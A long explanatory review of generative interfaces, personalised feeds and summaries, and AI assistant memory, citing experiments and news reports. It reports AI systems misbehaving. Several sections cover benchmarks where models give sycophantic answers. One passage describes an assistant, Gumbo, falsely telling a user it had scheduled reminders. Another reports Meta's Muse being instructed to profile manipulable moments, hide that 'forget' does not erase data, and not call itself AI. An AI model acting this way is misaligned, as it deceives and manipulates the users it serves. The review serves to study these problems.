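Google tested the system on 92 requests from a public chatbot comparison site. Two raters compared each pair of results and could say they had no preference.

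| Generated page compared with | Preferred the generated page | Preferred the alternative |
|---|---|---|
| The model's answer as formatted text | 82.8% | 13.9% |
| The top Google search result | 90.0% | 6.7% |
| A page made by a human expert | 35.3% | 50.0% |

The experts were freelance web developers who were paid $100 to $130 per page and spent three to five hours on each. The software takes a minute or two, so matching or beating their work half the time is impressive.

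That minute or two didn't affect the ratings because the raters saw finished pages. Displaying each page while the model is still writing it roughly halves the delay, but that is still a long wait for a simple answer. If text takes 5 seconds to arrive and a page takes 60, the page has to save the user at least 55 seconds of reading or further questions to make up for the wait. That seems likely when the user is planning a two-week road trip, but impossible when the whole answer is the number 897. The raters also weren't the people who had made the requests, so their preferences don't show whether anyone planned a better trip.

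Newer models made far fewer technical errors. On the same requests, 60% of outputs from Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite had errors, compared with 29% from Gemini 2.0 Flash and none from Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro or Gemini 3. Leviathan and colleagues still list occasional faults in the code as a limitation. A page that runs without errors can also contain false information, such as the wrong opening time for a museum.

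Some studies use a language model to rate generated interfaces, which is quicker than asking people but less reliable. In *Generative Interfaces for Language Models* (2025), Claude 3.7's scores agreed with people's choices 69% of the time. The researchers warn that models used this way tend to prefer longer answers, which could unfairly favour generated interfaces over plain text.

Google and OpenAI now offer this kind of interface to the public. The AI summaries in Google Search can build interactive tools, as Southern reported in *Google's Generated Interfaces Could Compete With Tool Pages* (2026). ChatGPT gained a similar feature on 7 October, according to Fernandez's *Generative UI* (2026). If someone asks it to compare three business offers, it can respond with sliders for the number of staff that update the costs as the user moves them. It can also show part of the interface while generating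 the rest, which makes the wait easier to tolerate.

A more cautious approach is to let the model arrange only ready-made parts. Google's A2UI, a set of rules for passing interfaces from AI agents to apps, works this way. As Motwani explains in *A2UI 1.0* (2026), the agent describes what to show, and the app draws it using components its developers have registered. Buttons therefore look and behave as they do elsewhere in the app, but the agent can't provide a type of control the developers haven't registered.

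### Stability when every screen is new

The older experiments found that moving items harms users who have learned where they are. This objection hardly applies to a newly generated page that someone uses once, because the user hasn't learned its layout. Gajos and colleagues discuss an early precedent, a 1985 study of a telephone directory that restructured its menus around the names people looked up most. It was faster than a fixed directory despite the changing menus, perhaps because it had over a thousand entries and users never learned their positions.

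Repeated tasks are different because people already know the layout. Suppose an employee takes 60 seconds to fill in a familiar expenses form each week. A generated form that asks only for what is needed takes 40 seconds, plus another 15 for the employee to find their way around because the layout is new every time. That saves 5 seconds if the form is right. But if one form in five leaves out a field they need, and getting it added takes a minute, the average rises to 67 seconds, which is slower than the old form. If the generated layout stayed the same from week to week, most of the 15 seconds would disappear and the average would fall to about 52.

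The 2008 finding that accuracy mattered more than predictability doesn't settle the question either, because people could tolerate a random toolbar only while the usual buttons were still there when it failed. If a generated screen replaces the whole application and leaves something out, users may have nowhere else to look and have to ask for another screen. A generated panel beside an unchanged application would keep the main advantage of the split interface, so the model could be wrong fairly often without doing much harm.

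Language models don't naturally provide this stability. *The role of large language models in UI/UX design* (2025), a review of 38 studies, reports that the same prompt can produce inconsistent results. Leviathan and colleagues made pages look more alike by specifying colours and fonts in the instructions. That helps with appearance, but users also need the "save" button to stay where they learned to find it.

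*Maru* (2026) stores what the user valued about earlier screens as rules they can read and edit, so that they don't have to explain their preferences again each time the system generates a screen. The rules do a similar job to SUPPLE's penalty for unfamiliarity, which is a single number. In a study with 12 people, keeping earlier choices sometimes helped and sometimes got in the way, and the researchers concluded that persistence needs limits. For example, a layout that works well for comparing flats may work poorly for planning the move.

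Continuity also matters within a single session. In *Generative Experiences for Digital Mental Health Interventions* (2026), a randomised study of AI-generated activities, participants' comments suggested that an activity felt less personal when a step didn't build on the previous ones. Some steps, such as a breathing exercise, could be generic as long as the whole sequence responded to the person's situation.

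Besides keeping its screens consistent, a system has to find out which design each person wants. In *Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces* (2026), 20 people each judged the same 600 pairs of generated interfaces. Their agreement was only 0.25, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Two people might both care about colour, for example, and still choose opposite designs. A single style that raters like on average will therefore disappoint many users.

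To address this, the researchers asked each new user to judge a few pairs, then gave more weight to earlier participants whose preferences fit those answers. Twelve new users preferred the resulting interfaces to ones based on shared design guidelines, and even to ones based on their own written preferences. Findlater and McGrenere's participants chose their own four menu commands very well, but they had just used the menu 200 times and only had to click on arrows. It is much harder to describe what you want from a screen you have never seen.

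## Selecting and summarising information for each user

A screen has limited room, so the system also has to choose what to put on it. A video service has far more videos than anyone could watch, and an assistant that writes a morning brief may have to reduce 200 new messages and documents to three lines. Most systems do this in stages.

The system first collects *candidates*, a set of items small enough to examine closely. A news app, for example, might take today's stories from the sources and subjects a user follows. It then scores each candidate for this user, usually by predicting whether they will open it or how long they will look at it. Finally, it ranks the candidates and shows the top few. Increasingly, a language model then summarises these in a line under each item or in a short briefing covering them all.

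Later stages can't recover what an earlier one left out. The ranking model never scores a story that wasn't among the candidates, and a summary of three emails won't mention a fourth. Summarising also selects within each item. If a school newsletter covers a cake sale, a new uniform and a change to pick-up times, a one-line summary may have room for only one.

### How one wrong guess hides an item

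Suppose a morning brief has room for three items, and the system scores each one by multiplying the user's estimated interest by the item's importance. It estimates interest from how often the user has opened similar items:

interest = (number opened + 1) / (number shown + 2)

A system can estimate a user's interest in a type of item as (items opened + 1) / (items received + 2). The estimate starts at 0.5, when the system knows nothing, and moves towards the share of items the user opens. For example, if a user has opened one of the last eight emails from their child's school because their partner normally deals with them, their estimated interest is 2/10, or 0.2. If the partner is away this week, the estimate is still 0.2, even though the user may now need to read those emails.

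| Item | Estimated interest | Importance | Score | In the brief? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A client wants a revised quote | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.54 | Yes |
| Colleagues are discussing a new logo | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.40 | Yes |
| A parcel will arrive tomorrow | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.35 | Yes |
| An industry newsletter has come out | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.24 | No |
| The school will close at noon today | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.18 | No |

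The system correctly identified the school's email as the most important item, and its record of what the user had opened was accurate. But it wrongly treated not opening these emails as a sign of not caring what is in them. With an interest of 0.9, the email would have scored 0.81 and come first.

The mistake is also hard to correct. The user would have to open the next four school emails in a row to raise their estimated interest to 0.43, just enough to move this email into third place. But they are less likely to open emails that the brief leaves out. If the system counts the hidden email as one they ignored, the estimate falls to 0.18.

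When an assistant makes a bad suggestion, the user can see it and dismiss it, but this brief would look normal. Critics of personalisation call this problem the "threat of invisibility", according to *Modelling opinion dynamics in the age of algorithmic personalisation*, because what people don't see may matter as much as what they do. A designer could reserve one of the three places for the most important item, regardless of the user's interests, or add a link to everything the system left out. The reserved place would sometimes go to something the user doesn't want, but that is a small loss compared with leaving a child at a locked school.

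### Does filtering reduce information overload?

Information overload occurs when people receive more information than they can process in the time available, so they make worse decisions. The most direct way to measure it is to vary the amount of information people receive and check the quality of their decisions. Researchers often measure mental effort instead, by asking people to rate their workload or by recording physical signs such as pupil size.

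These measures don't always give the same result. In *Towards Gaze-Informed AI Disclosure Interfaces* (2026), people read news articles with labels about how the publisher had used AI. The labels changed how long readers' eyes rested on the text and how often their eyes moved, but made no significant difference to pupil size or to workload ratings on the standard NASA-TLX questionnaire. A study using only the questionnaire would have missed the change in attention. None of these measures shows whether readers understood the articles less well.

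As supporters of personalisation argue, a social platform with millions of new posts a day would surely be much more demanding to use without it, but that doesn't mean adding another layer of selection or summary will help.

In *Exploring AI-Augmented Sensemaking of Patient-Generated Health Data* (2026), healthcare professionals who work to reduce patients' risk of heart disease examined data the patients had collected about themselves, with and without AI summaries. Fifteen of them said the summaries were valuable for reducing overload and making sense of the data. But they didn't rate the system as significantly more usable with summaries, and feeling less overloaded doesn't necessarily mean making better decisions. The summaries also changed which data they examined more closely, which saves time if a summary highlights the right problem but could lead a clinician away from one it omits.

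Evidence from web search is less encouraging. *AI Overviews in Academic Search* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Rolon-Merette and colleagues in which Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, didn't reduce cognitive workload. This may be because people who read both the summary and the results have more to read.

The same problem could affect the morning briefs that assistants such as Duet send without being asked. Suppose someone has 40 new messages that take 30 seconds each to read, or 20 minutes in total, and the brief takes two minutes. If they then open only five messages, they spend 4.5 minutes reading and save 15.5. If they don't trust the brief and read every message anyway, they spend 22 minutes, two more than they would have without it.

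Omissions can lose users more time than a brief saves them. If one brief in 20 leaves out something that takes eight hours to put right, the average loss is 24 minutes per brief, more than the 15.5 minutes saved. Researchers who only timed people reading their messages would count these briefs as a success.

A brief reduces interruptions only if other notifications stop. Apple's Reduce Interruptions setting does this by showing only notifications that might need immediate attention. Apple's example is a text about picking up a child early from daycare. The aim is sensible, but the user has to depend on the software to recognise the same kind of message that the brief in the earlier example hid.

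### Do personalised feeds narrow people's views?

A *filter bubble* forms when personalised selection mostly shows people information they already agree with. A *rabbit hole* leads them to increasingly extreme material. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested both ideas on a website that looked like YouTube, in four experiments with 8,883 people in total.

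In the first three experiments, participants watched a video about gun control or the minimum wage, then chose what to watch next from four recommendations. They could watch up to five videos, and the sessions lasted 23 minutes on average. A balanced version of the site recommended two videos from each side of the debate, while a slanted version recommended three that agreed with the video the participant had just watched and one that disagreed.

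With slanted recommendations, liberal videos made up 6 percentage points more of liberals' choices and 12 points less of conservatives' choices. But opinions hardly moved, and on a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative), nearly all the differences were too small to distinguish from zero. The exceptions were in one of the minimum-wage experiments, where conservatives moved 0.03 to the right and moderates who had started with a conservative video moved 0.05.

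The fourth experiment used fixed sequences of videos that either stayed equally extreme or became more extreme. Increasing extremity had no detectable effect on opinions. Being assigned liberal or conservative videos did affect moderates, so the videos could persuade people.

This is good evidence that a slanted list doesn't quickly change what most people think. But the slant was weak because it shifted with the viewer's choices. Someone who chose a video from the other side was then offered three more from that side. A person choosing at random would have picked videos from their original side about 62% of the time with the slanted list and 50% with the balanced one, a difference of about half a video over four choices. The observed differences were between a quarter and half a video per person.

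The recommendations also did not depend on viewing history. They came from YouTube's network of related videos, and everyone who watched the same video received recommendations from the same network. The experiments therefore tested slanted selection more than personalised selection.

### Longer experiments on real feeds

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) studied 4,965 US users of X for about seven weeks in 2023. X let users choose between a chronological feed of posts from accounts they followed and an algorithmic feed, which reordered those posts and added others. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of the two feeds, so some had to switch and others kept the feed they already used.

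| Share of users | Kept chronological feed | Switched to algorithmic feed | Kept algorithmic feed | Switched to chronological feed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Considered the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Had a negative view of Ukraine's president | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
| Followed conservative accounts | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

Turning the algorithm on moved people's opinions to the right, but turning it off didn't move them back. Gauthier and colleagues think this is partly because the algorithm led people to follow conservative activists, whose posts would still appear in a chronological feed. Among people who started with a chronological feed, those who switched to the algorithmic one ended up following accounts that would have put 60% more conservative posts in their chronological feed.

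This could also explain why a large experiment on Facebook and Instagram in 2020 found no political effects when researchers replaced the algorithmic feed with a chronological one. The algorithm may already have influenced whom people followed. Another possible explanation for the results on X is that the people who had chosen the chronological feed before the experiment differed from the rest in ways the researchers couldn't measure, and reacted differently to the same posts.

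Conservative material made up 9.3% of the political posts Democrats saw in X's algorithmic feed, compared with 5.4% in the chronological feed, so the effect was not really a filter bubble. Posts from news organisations fell from 27% of the chronological feed to 11% of the algorithmic one. Opinions seem to have changed mostly among Republicans and independents, while party loyalty and hostility between the parties did not change significantly.

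*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a better ranking of social media posts could make people less hostile to the other political party. 9,386 users of Facebook, Reddit and X installed a browser extension that intercepted the first 30 to 50 items each platform had selected. The extension left some users' feeds unchanged and applied one of five alternative rankings to the rest, for up to six months around the 2024 US election. One ranking moved up posts that showed qualities such as compassion and reasoning, while another added news from 95 credible sources with a range of political views.

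Together, the new rankings reduced hostility by about 0.03 standard deviations, enough to move someone in the middle of the group past only about 1% of the others. On a 100-point scale, the gap between how warmly people felt about their own party and the other one shrank by 1.5 points. This change is small, but it offsets about two and a half years of growth in the gap, which has widened by an average of 0.6 points a year over recent decades.

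The changes didn't improve people's knowledge of the news, and users reported slightly more negative experiences on the platforms. The extension had no effect on phones, where participants could still see the ordinary feeds. Stray and colleagues expect a larger effect if the platforms adopt the new rankings themselves, partly because people would then have a reason to change what they post. That is plausible, but their experiment couldn't test it.

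### Why the effects are small, and what the trials can miss

A feed is only one influence on what people see. Liu and colleagues review evidence that many people reach political videos through links on other websites, and that viewers of extreme channels tend to subscribe to them already. In their own experiments, people chose videos from their own side slightly more often than chance, even when the list was balanced. Liu and colleagues also found that YouTube's recommendations after an extreme video were, if anything, slightly more moderate.

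However, an average can hide a serious effect on a few people. If one viewer in 100 moved halfway across Liu and colleagues' opinion scale, the average would change by only 0.005, while their first three experiments could reliably detect changes of about 0.02 to 0.04. YouTube has more than two billion monthly users, so 1% would be over 20 million people.

The effects over several years are also hard to know. Philine Widmer, who worked on the X experiment, told PsyPost that its effects on opinion were small, at 0.08 to 0.12 standard deviations, but had appeared after only seven weeks, while people have been using algorithmic feeds for years. The effects might accumulate, or they might level off quickly. People who had just switched to the algorithmic feed ended up with much the same view of Ukraine's president as people who had been using it all along, but the two groups differed before the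 experiment, so this is only weak evidence that the effects level off.

Trials that turn personalisation off can be especially misleading. If a system has already changed whom someone follows, what they know or what they like, removing it for a few weeks won't show what they would be like if they had never used it. Researchers can learn more by studying people who haven't used the system before, but such people are increasingly hard to find.

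### Learning about something new through a filter

People usually have opinions about gun control before they watch a video on it. Personalised selection may have more influence when they know nothing about a subject, because they can't tell what is missing. Bahg, Sloutsky and Turner, in *Algorithmic personalization of information can cause inaccurate generalization and overconfidence* (2025), tested this by teaching people about imaginary aliens.

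The aliens belonged to eight categories and had six visual features, such as brightness and curvature. Grey boxes covered the features, and participants clicked on a box to reveal the one underneath. The control group saw a random selection of aliens and had to look at every feature. An active-learning group chose which categories to study. In three other groups, an algorithm selected the aliens.

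The algorithm was a simplified version of one for recommending YouTube videos. It estimated how likely a person was to look at each feature, using the same formula as the morning brief in the earlier example, and then predicted how many features they would uncover on each of 32 aliens. It kept the 12 aliens with the highest predictions and picked one of these at random, favouring those with higher predictions. It then updated its estimates and repeated the process, for 128 rounds in total. The algorithm was therefore designed to get people to click, much as a commercial feed is, and not to teach them the categories.

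Participants in the personalised groups looked at fewer features and saw a narrower range of aliens. In the main analysis, 109 of the 120 people in these groups never saw at least one of the eight categories. When they later sorted new aliens, their mistakes showed a more distorted picture of the categories than the control group's. The active learners, who chose for themselves what to look at, saw all the categories about equally often and learned about as well as the control group.

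More worryingly, Dolan (2025) reports in *Personalization algorithms create an illusion of competence, study finds* that people in the personalised groups often gave wrong answers with high confidence, especially about aliens from categories they had rarely or never seen. They applied what they had learned from a few categories to all the others. An earlier analysis by Bahg, Day and Galdo suggests a reason: if people assume the features they haven't looked at resemble the ones they have, an unfamiliar alien will seem familiar.

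If someone new to Korean cinema watches two crime thrillers on a video service and it recommends 20 more, they may conclude that Korean films are mostly violent. They have good reason to feel knowledgeable after watching so many, and their recommendations don't include any Korean comedies.

The Debrief's *Personalization Algorithms* reports that personalisation alone is enough to "warp human understanding", which is too strong a conclusion from an artificial task about aliens with 20 people in each group. The results are also hard to extend to films, because viewers can read reviews or ask a friend, while the participants had no other source of information.

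The evidence is also stronger for some results than others. Bahg and colleagues' main measure compared the whole pattern of correct and incorrect answers with a perfect score. On this measure, the data were between about 4 and 30 times as likely if personalisation distorted learning as if it made no difference. For the percentage of correct answers, the range was only about 1.4 to 10. A separate test, in which people judged whether two aliens belonged to the same category, didn't support the hypothesis. Personalisation had no clear effect with a third arrangement of the categories, which was so difficult that even the control group confused them.

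People may react very differently when they know about the filter. In an online experiment with 200 people, Zhong and Deng, in *When Personalization Backfires*, presented the same reviews either as a general summary or as content filtered to match the reader's preferences. People who thought the reviews were filtered felt less confident about their decisions, apparently because they wondered what was missing. A label might therefore protect people from overconfidence, but here it also made them doubt information that was no less complete. It would be more useful to tell them what the filter had removed, for example that the service has 300 Korean comedies they haven't seen.

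### When the summary is wrong

A filter can mislead people even if every item it shows is accurate, but a summary can also introduce false information. Apple's phones, tablets and computers have a feature that condenses long or numerous notifications so users can scan them quickly. In December 2024, it summarised a BBC headline as "Luigi Mangione shoots himself". Mangione, who had been charged with murdering an American insurance executive, had not shot himself. Willison (2024) describes this case and another, in which the feature reduced a New York Times headline about an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister to "Netanyahu arrested".

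The second mistake shows that omitting one word, in this case "warrant", can make a summary false. The International Criminal Court had issued a warrant for Netanyahu's arrest, but nobody had arrested him. The summary would have seemed believable to someone who had been following the news, so they would have had little reason to open the article.

Willison understood that a small language model on the device, with about three billion parameters, was writing the summaries. He concluded that leaving headlines to a language model without human review is irresponsible. Nobody could review summaries of everyone's private messages, but a publisher sends the same headline to many people, so an editor could write a shorter version once. A headline is also already a summary, so condensing it further gains little and is hard to do safely.

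On 16 January 2025, after complaints from news organisations, Apple turned off AI notification summaries for news and entertainment apps in a test version of its next software update. It told Silicon Republic (2025) that the summaries would be "temporarily unavailable" while it worked on improvements. *Apple Pausing AI Notification Summaries for News* (Brome, 2025) reports that, for other apps, Apple put summaries in italics, made it clearer that the feature was still in testing, and made it easier to turn off for individual apps. Users can tell from the italics that software wrote a summary, but not whether the summary is wrong.

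Apple brought news summaries back later in 2025 with iOS 26, along with a warning that they could change the meaning of a headline. Since iPadOS 18.4, the iPad has also been able to choose which notifications take priority. In September 2026, Apple released iOS 27 with what Christoffel (2026), in *Apple Intelligence has 20+ brand new features in iOS 27*, describes as the next generation of its AI. The mistakes from 2024 are therefore weak evidence of how often today's summaries are wrong.

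Even a low error rate can produce many false summaries. Suppose one summary in 1,000 reverses the meaning of the original, and each person receives 50 a day. Each user would get a false one about every 20 days and might never notice. Ten million users would receive 500,000 false summaries a day between them, and when the original is a major news story, thousands of people could receive the same false report at once.

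## Building and using a long-term profile of the user

A false entry in an assistant's profile of a user can spoil its answers for months, whereas a false news summary misleads a reader about only one story. A true entry can also spoil answers for months if the assistant uses it where it isn't relevant.

### From a conversation to a memory

Suppose someone asking for a recipe mentions that they no longer eat meat. An assistant with a memory *extracts* a statement from the conversation, such as "User is vegetarian", and *stores* it with a date and sometimes a confidence score. When the user asks for a restaurant three weeks later, the assistant *retrieves* the statement and passes it to the language model along with the question. If the user later mentions enjoying a steak, the assistant should *revise* or delete the entry.

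Any of these steps can fail. The user may have said only that they were cutting down on meat. A search for entries related to "somewhere to take my parents" may not find one about diet. After the steak, the store may contain two contradictory entries, with nothing to show which is current.

Many products give the model a fixed list of memories at the start of every conversation instead of searching for relevant ones. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen et al., 2026) cites evidence that ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini usually do this. It avoids missed entries, but it also gives the model irrelevant information, such as the user's diet when it is helping with their tax return.

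### General User Models

*Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (Shaikh, Sapkota and colleagues, 2025) describes a more elaborate system, the general user model (GUM). Like Coco, it can work from screenshots, but it is designed to draw conclusions that stay useful after the screen has changed.

A general user model (GUM) consists of sentences about the user, called propositions. Each has a confidence score, a written reason, links to the evidence and a score for how quickly it goes out of date. A wedding invitation on the screen produces "User is invited to friend's wedding" with a confidence of 1.0. It also produces "User needs to buy or rent a suit" with a confidence of 0.4, because the invitation doesn't mention clothes.

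Before recording something, the system runs an audit to decide whether the user would want it recorded. The audit checks what the GUM already contains about how this person shares information. If a professor often discusses course materials with colleagues but never shares passwords, the system should record an email about a lecture and block a bank login.

To answer a request, the system searches for related propositions and reduces the relevance of older ones:

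adjusted relevance = relevance × *e*^(−2*αt*)

Here *t* is the proposition's age in days and *α* is its decay score. At a score of 0.6, which might suit "User is debugging a memory leak", a proposition loses 70% of its relevance in a day. Even at 0.1, the lowest score, it loses 86% in ten days. A lasting fact such as an allergy would therefore need frequent confirmation to stay relevant, unless the application turned decay off, which the system allows. The search also penalises propositions that repeat ones it has already chosen.

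When new evidence arrives, a language model rewrites the related propositions. In one example, the GUM contained "User periodically views ice cream recipes while writing", with a confidence of 6 out of 10. After the user sent a colleague some recipes during a meeting, the model revised this to say that the user "is regularly distracted by ice cream recipes", with a confidence of 10. One more message is weak support for such a large change. A proposition whose confidence falls to zero stays in the store, but searches skip it by default.

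### How accurate the profile is

Eighteen people gave a GUM their last 200 emails and judged a sample of its propositions. They marked 76% as correct, including all those with the highest confidence. Versions without retrieval, or without both retrieval and revision, were about as accurate, at 73% and 74%, but participants preferred the full version's propositions.

Shaikh and colleagues also measured calibration with the Brier score:

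Brier score = (1/*n*) Σ (*p*ᵢ − *y*ᵢ)²

For each of the *n* propositions, *p*ᵢ is the confidence and *y*ᵢ is 1 if the proposition is correct and 0 if it isn't. Lower scores are better. The full GUM scored 0.17, compared with 0.36 without retrieval. Most of the full GUM's error came from underconfidence.

The researchers describe this as well calibrated, but a system that gave every proposition a confidence of 76% would have had a Brier score of 0.18. In a later trial with screenshots, 79% of propositions were correct, but the Brier score was 0.28, worse than the 0.25 a system would get by giving every proposition 50%. An assistant that compared these confidences with an action threshold would often stay silent when it should help.

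That trial tested Gumbo, an assistant that uses a GUM to make suggestions and carry some of them out. Five people ran it for five days, and on the first day it only observed them. They rated a quarter of its suggestions 6 or 7 out of 7. One person who was moving across the country got a plan that accounted for their budget, roommate and moving date, even though half the messages with the roommate weren't in English. Two of the five people wanted to keep Gumbo afterwards.

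About a fifth of the suggestions were on the right track but failed when Gumbo tried to carry them out. It told one person it had scheduled reminders, which it had no way to do. The participants knew the researchers directly or through an acquaintance, and one said they would never have installed it for a stranger. The trial shows that a broad profile can produce very good suggestions, but not how often an ordinary user would get one.

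The profiles contained some odd mistakes. One GUM inferred with fairly high confidence that a phishing email reflected the user's interests. An attacker could send messages designed to change a profile, and every application that relied on it would then use the false entry.

Some correct propositions were also unwelcome. The system inferred that one person was unhappy with their job and that another felt pressured by unread email. The second person felt "validated", but another participant found such judgments off-putting. A user may want help that depends on a candid assessment of them without wanting to read it.

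### What Muse records

In these studies, the GUMs ran on machines that the participants or researchers controlled. Meta's Muse, which had about 4 million users by early October 2026, keeps its profiles in Meta's cloud. Users can open the files that contain Muse's internal instructions, and Time's *Meta’s Muse AI Agent Is Building a Dossier On You* (2026) describes their contents.

Every hour, Muse updates pages about the user and about people mentioned in the chats, messages and emails it has read. The pages record how the user met each person, their shared interests and disputes, and the "tensions and alliances" in their social group. Every night, Muse also analyses the day's conversations with the user.

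Muse is instructed to infer goals that users "have not said out loud" and to note which prompts work on them. One example is, "This user responds better to short nudges after 10 PM." Muse could use such a note to find a time that is convenient for the user, or one when the user is too tired to object, so these notes raise questions about autonomy as much as memory.

The instructions also tell Muse to strengthen its relationship with the user by noticing inside jokes and memorable phrases. They include the line "You are becoming someone", and in voice mode Muse must not call itself "AI" or mention lacking emotions. These instructions could encourage people to confide more in Muse, which would add more to the profile.

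A Meta spokesperson did not dispute the findings, and said Muse remembers what matters most to users, including information they choose to share about others, so that it can be helpful. Each user's Muse runs on a separate virtual machine, and Meta says it doesn't share the data with its advertising system or with other users' agents.

However, the instructions direct agents to share general lessons, such as when nudges are most persuasive, after removing names and other identifying details. Meta told Time that it uses these lessons to improve the whole product and doesn't pass them directly from one machine to another. It also plans to offer encryption that would prevent even Meta from reading a user's data, but the option wasn't available when the article appeared.

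Meta also said that users stay in control because they can tell Muse to "forget" specific things. Forgetting something doesn't necessarily erase the message where the user shared it, and the instructions tell Muse not to mention this. Many people would reasonably take "forget" to mean that the information is gone. If software later reread the message, it could extract the same fact again.

Meta deserves some credit for letting users read the files, so they can check what Muse has recorded. But many may not know the files exist. If the entries were as accurate as a GUM's, about one in four would be wrong, and someone who never looked would be unlikely to notice. *Meta’s Mass Data Collection Is Not A-Muse-ing*, published by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American campaign group, warns that the word "agent" can wrongly suggest that the software has a duty to act in its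 user's best interest.

### When a true memory gives a bad answer

An assistant can over-personalise an answer even when everything in its profile is correct. The simplest case is *irrelevant use*, where the assistant brings in personal details that have no bearing on the question. *OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,700 questions based on the long conversation histories of 20 people. For example, if someone who often talks about cooking asks about the difference between HTTP and HTTPS, the answer should not use kitchen metaphors.

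The benchmark also measures repetition across answers to related questions and sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear rather than what is accurate. Adding memory reduced the overall scores by 26% to 61%, depending on the model and memory system. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because a model without a memory can't bring a user's hobbies into an unrelated answer. But it shows that models often fail to ignore information they don't need.

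The memory systems over-personalised partly because they retrieved entries even when nothing in the store was relevant. The models then gave the retrieved text more than twice as much attention as the question, after allowing for length. A system with better recall can still over-personalise more. With GPT-4o-mini, a system called MEMOS answered 78% of questions about past conversations correctly, compared with 49% for simple retrieval, but it scored lower for avoiding over-personalisation (42, compared with 56 for simple retrieval).

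Stale facts cause a different problem, because a model may find a user's new preference without recognising that it replaces the old one. *MemSyco-Bench* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models follow a user's current preference after it has changed. DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered correctly 78% of the time when it had the full conversation, but between 51% and 78% of the time when it relied on a memory system, depending on which of seven it used. With a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, one system retrieved both preferences in almost 99% of cases, but the model answered only about 24% of those correctly.

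*Mixed contexts* occur when the assistant applies something from one part of a person's life to another. For example, it might leave required details out of a team report because the user prefers brief writing. Pulipaka and colleagues tested 18 models on 200 such cases, 200 that invited sycophancy, and 100 in which the model needed a memory to answer well.

| Model | Misapplied a memory from another context | Sycophantic answer | Failed to use a helpful memory fully |
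|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4% | 59% | 23% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 18% | 87.5% | 2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 59.5% | 100% | 4% |
| GPT-4o | 13% | 88% | 53% |
| Median of all 18 | 53% | 97.8% | 16.5% |

These rates are much higher than a user would see in everyday conversation, because the researchers searched for combinations of memories and questions that made models fail. All these models are also older than today's best. The researchers gave each model three attempts at the first two kinds of case and counted a failure if any went wrong. For a model with the median score for mixing contexts, the failure rate for a single answer could be anywhere from 22% to 53%.

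GPT-4o rarely misapplied a memory, but it failed to make full use of helpful ones more than half the time. Claude Opus 4.5 used almost all the helpful memories and still mixed contexts much less often than most models, so avoiding one mistake doesn't have to mean making the other.

*Stereotyping* is harder to measure, because a profile can lead to it even when every statement in the profile is true. An assistant that knows a user is 70 might simplify a technical answer, even though the user spent 40 years as an engineer. Shaikh and colleagues list bias as a risk of GUMs but didn't measure it. PersistBench tests for a related mistake, in which a model assumes that another person shares the user's traits. The average failure rate was 45% in cases designed to provoke this mistake.

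### Does memory make models more sycophantic?

The most realistic evidence comes from *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025), in which 38 American college students used a chatbot for two weeks, averaging 90 queries each. The researchers then gave five models ten personal dilemmas, adapted from Reddit posts in which readers had decided that the writer was in the wrong. They counted an answer as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the user had done anything wrong.

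Each model answered without any context, with a student's full conversations, and with a memory profile that software had extracted from those conversations.

| Model | Sycophantic answers without context | Change with full conversations | Change with a memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
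| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | No significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

For three of the models, a short profile had a much larger effect on sycophancy than the conversations it came from, possibly because the profile came with an instruction to personalise the answer. The content may matter less than it seems, because conversations unrelated to the user also raised sycophancy, by 9 points for Gemini and 15 for Llama. The students' gender and political views made no significant difference, although 38 people are too few to rule out a modest one.

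Jain and colleagues also studied whether explanations of political issues reflected the students' own views. The conversations alone made no difference. But when a model inferred a student's politics very accurately, its explanations moved towards those views by a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale. Some users would welcome that, but they might not realise that someone else would get a different explanation.

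Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, looked for the cause in the extraction step. They generated conversations in which a user expressed a mistaken belief about science, medicine or morality and later asked a related question. They measured how often a model gave the user's mistaken answer to a question it had answered correctly without context.

With the full conversation, GPT-5.2 did this on 5.7% of moral questions. With memories extracted by a commercial system called Mem0, the rate was 41.2%, and with two other memory systems it was 34.3% and 18.1%. On science and medical questions, the rate rose from 1.1% with the full conversation to between 2.6% and 3.7% with the memory systems.

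The extracted memories often kept the user's claim and left out the assistant's correction. When the assistant had challenged the user, Mem0's rate on moral questions barely changed, but when the user had also admitted the mistake, it fell from 42% to 7%. Extraction is only part of the explanation, because presenting the complete conversation to the model in the format used for memories still produced a rate of 21%. Models seem to treat information as more authoritative when it is presented as a memory.

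These results probably differ from Jain and colleagues' finding that memory had no significant effect on GPT 5.1, a model closely related to GPT-5.2, because the memories contained different things. The profiles of Jain and colleagues' students came from everyday use and had nothing to do with the dilemmas, whereas Bensal and colleagues' memories usually contained the mistaken belief that the question tested. A model might be largely unaffected by a general profile but still defer to the user when the profile contains their opinion on the subject they ask about.

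Memory can also affect factual answers when the user's current question is neutral. In Xiang and colleagues' tests, DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered 74% of objective questions correctly without memory, but 56% to 63% with the memory systems. A user who once repeated a myth about the Great Wall of China could hear it back from the assistant months later and take it as independent confirmation.

### What reduces the harm, and what it costs

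Telling the model to be careful with memories, or giving it fewer of them, can work, but both remedies also take away some of the help that memory provides.

| Remedy | Effect on misuse | Effect on useful memory |
|---|---|---|
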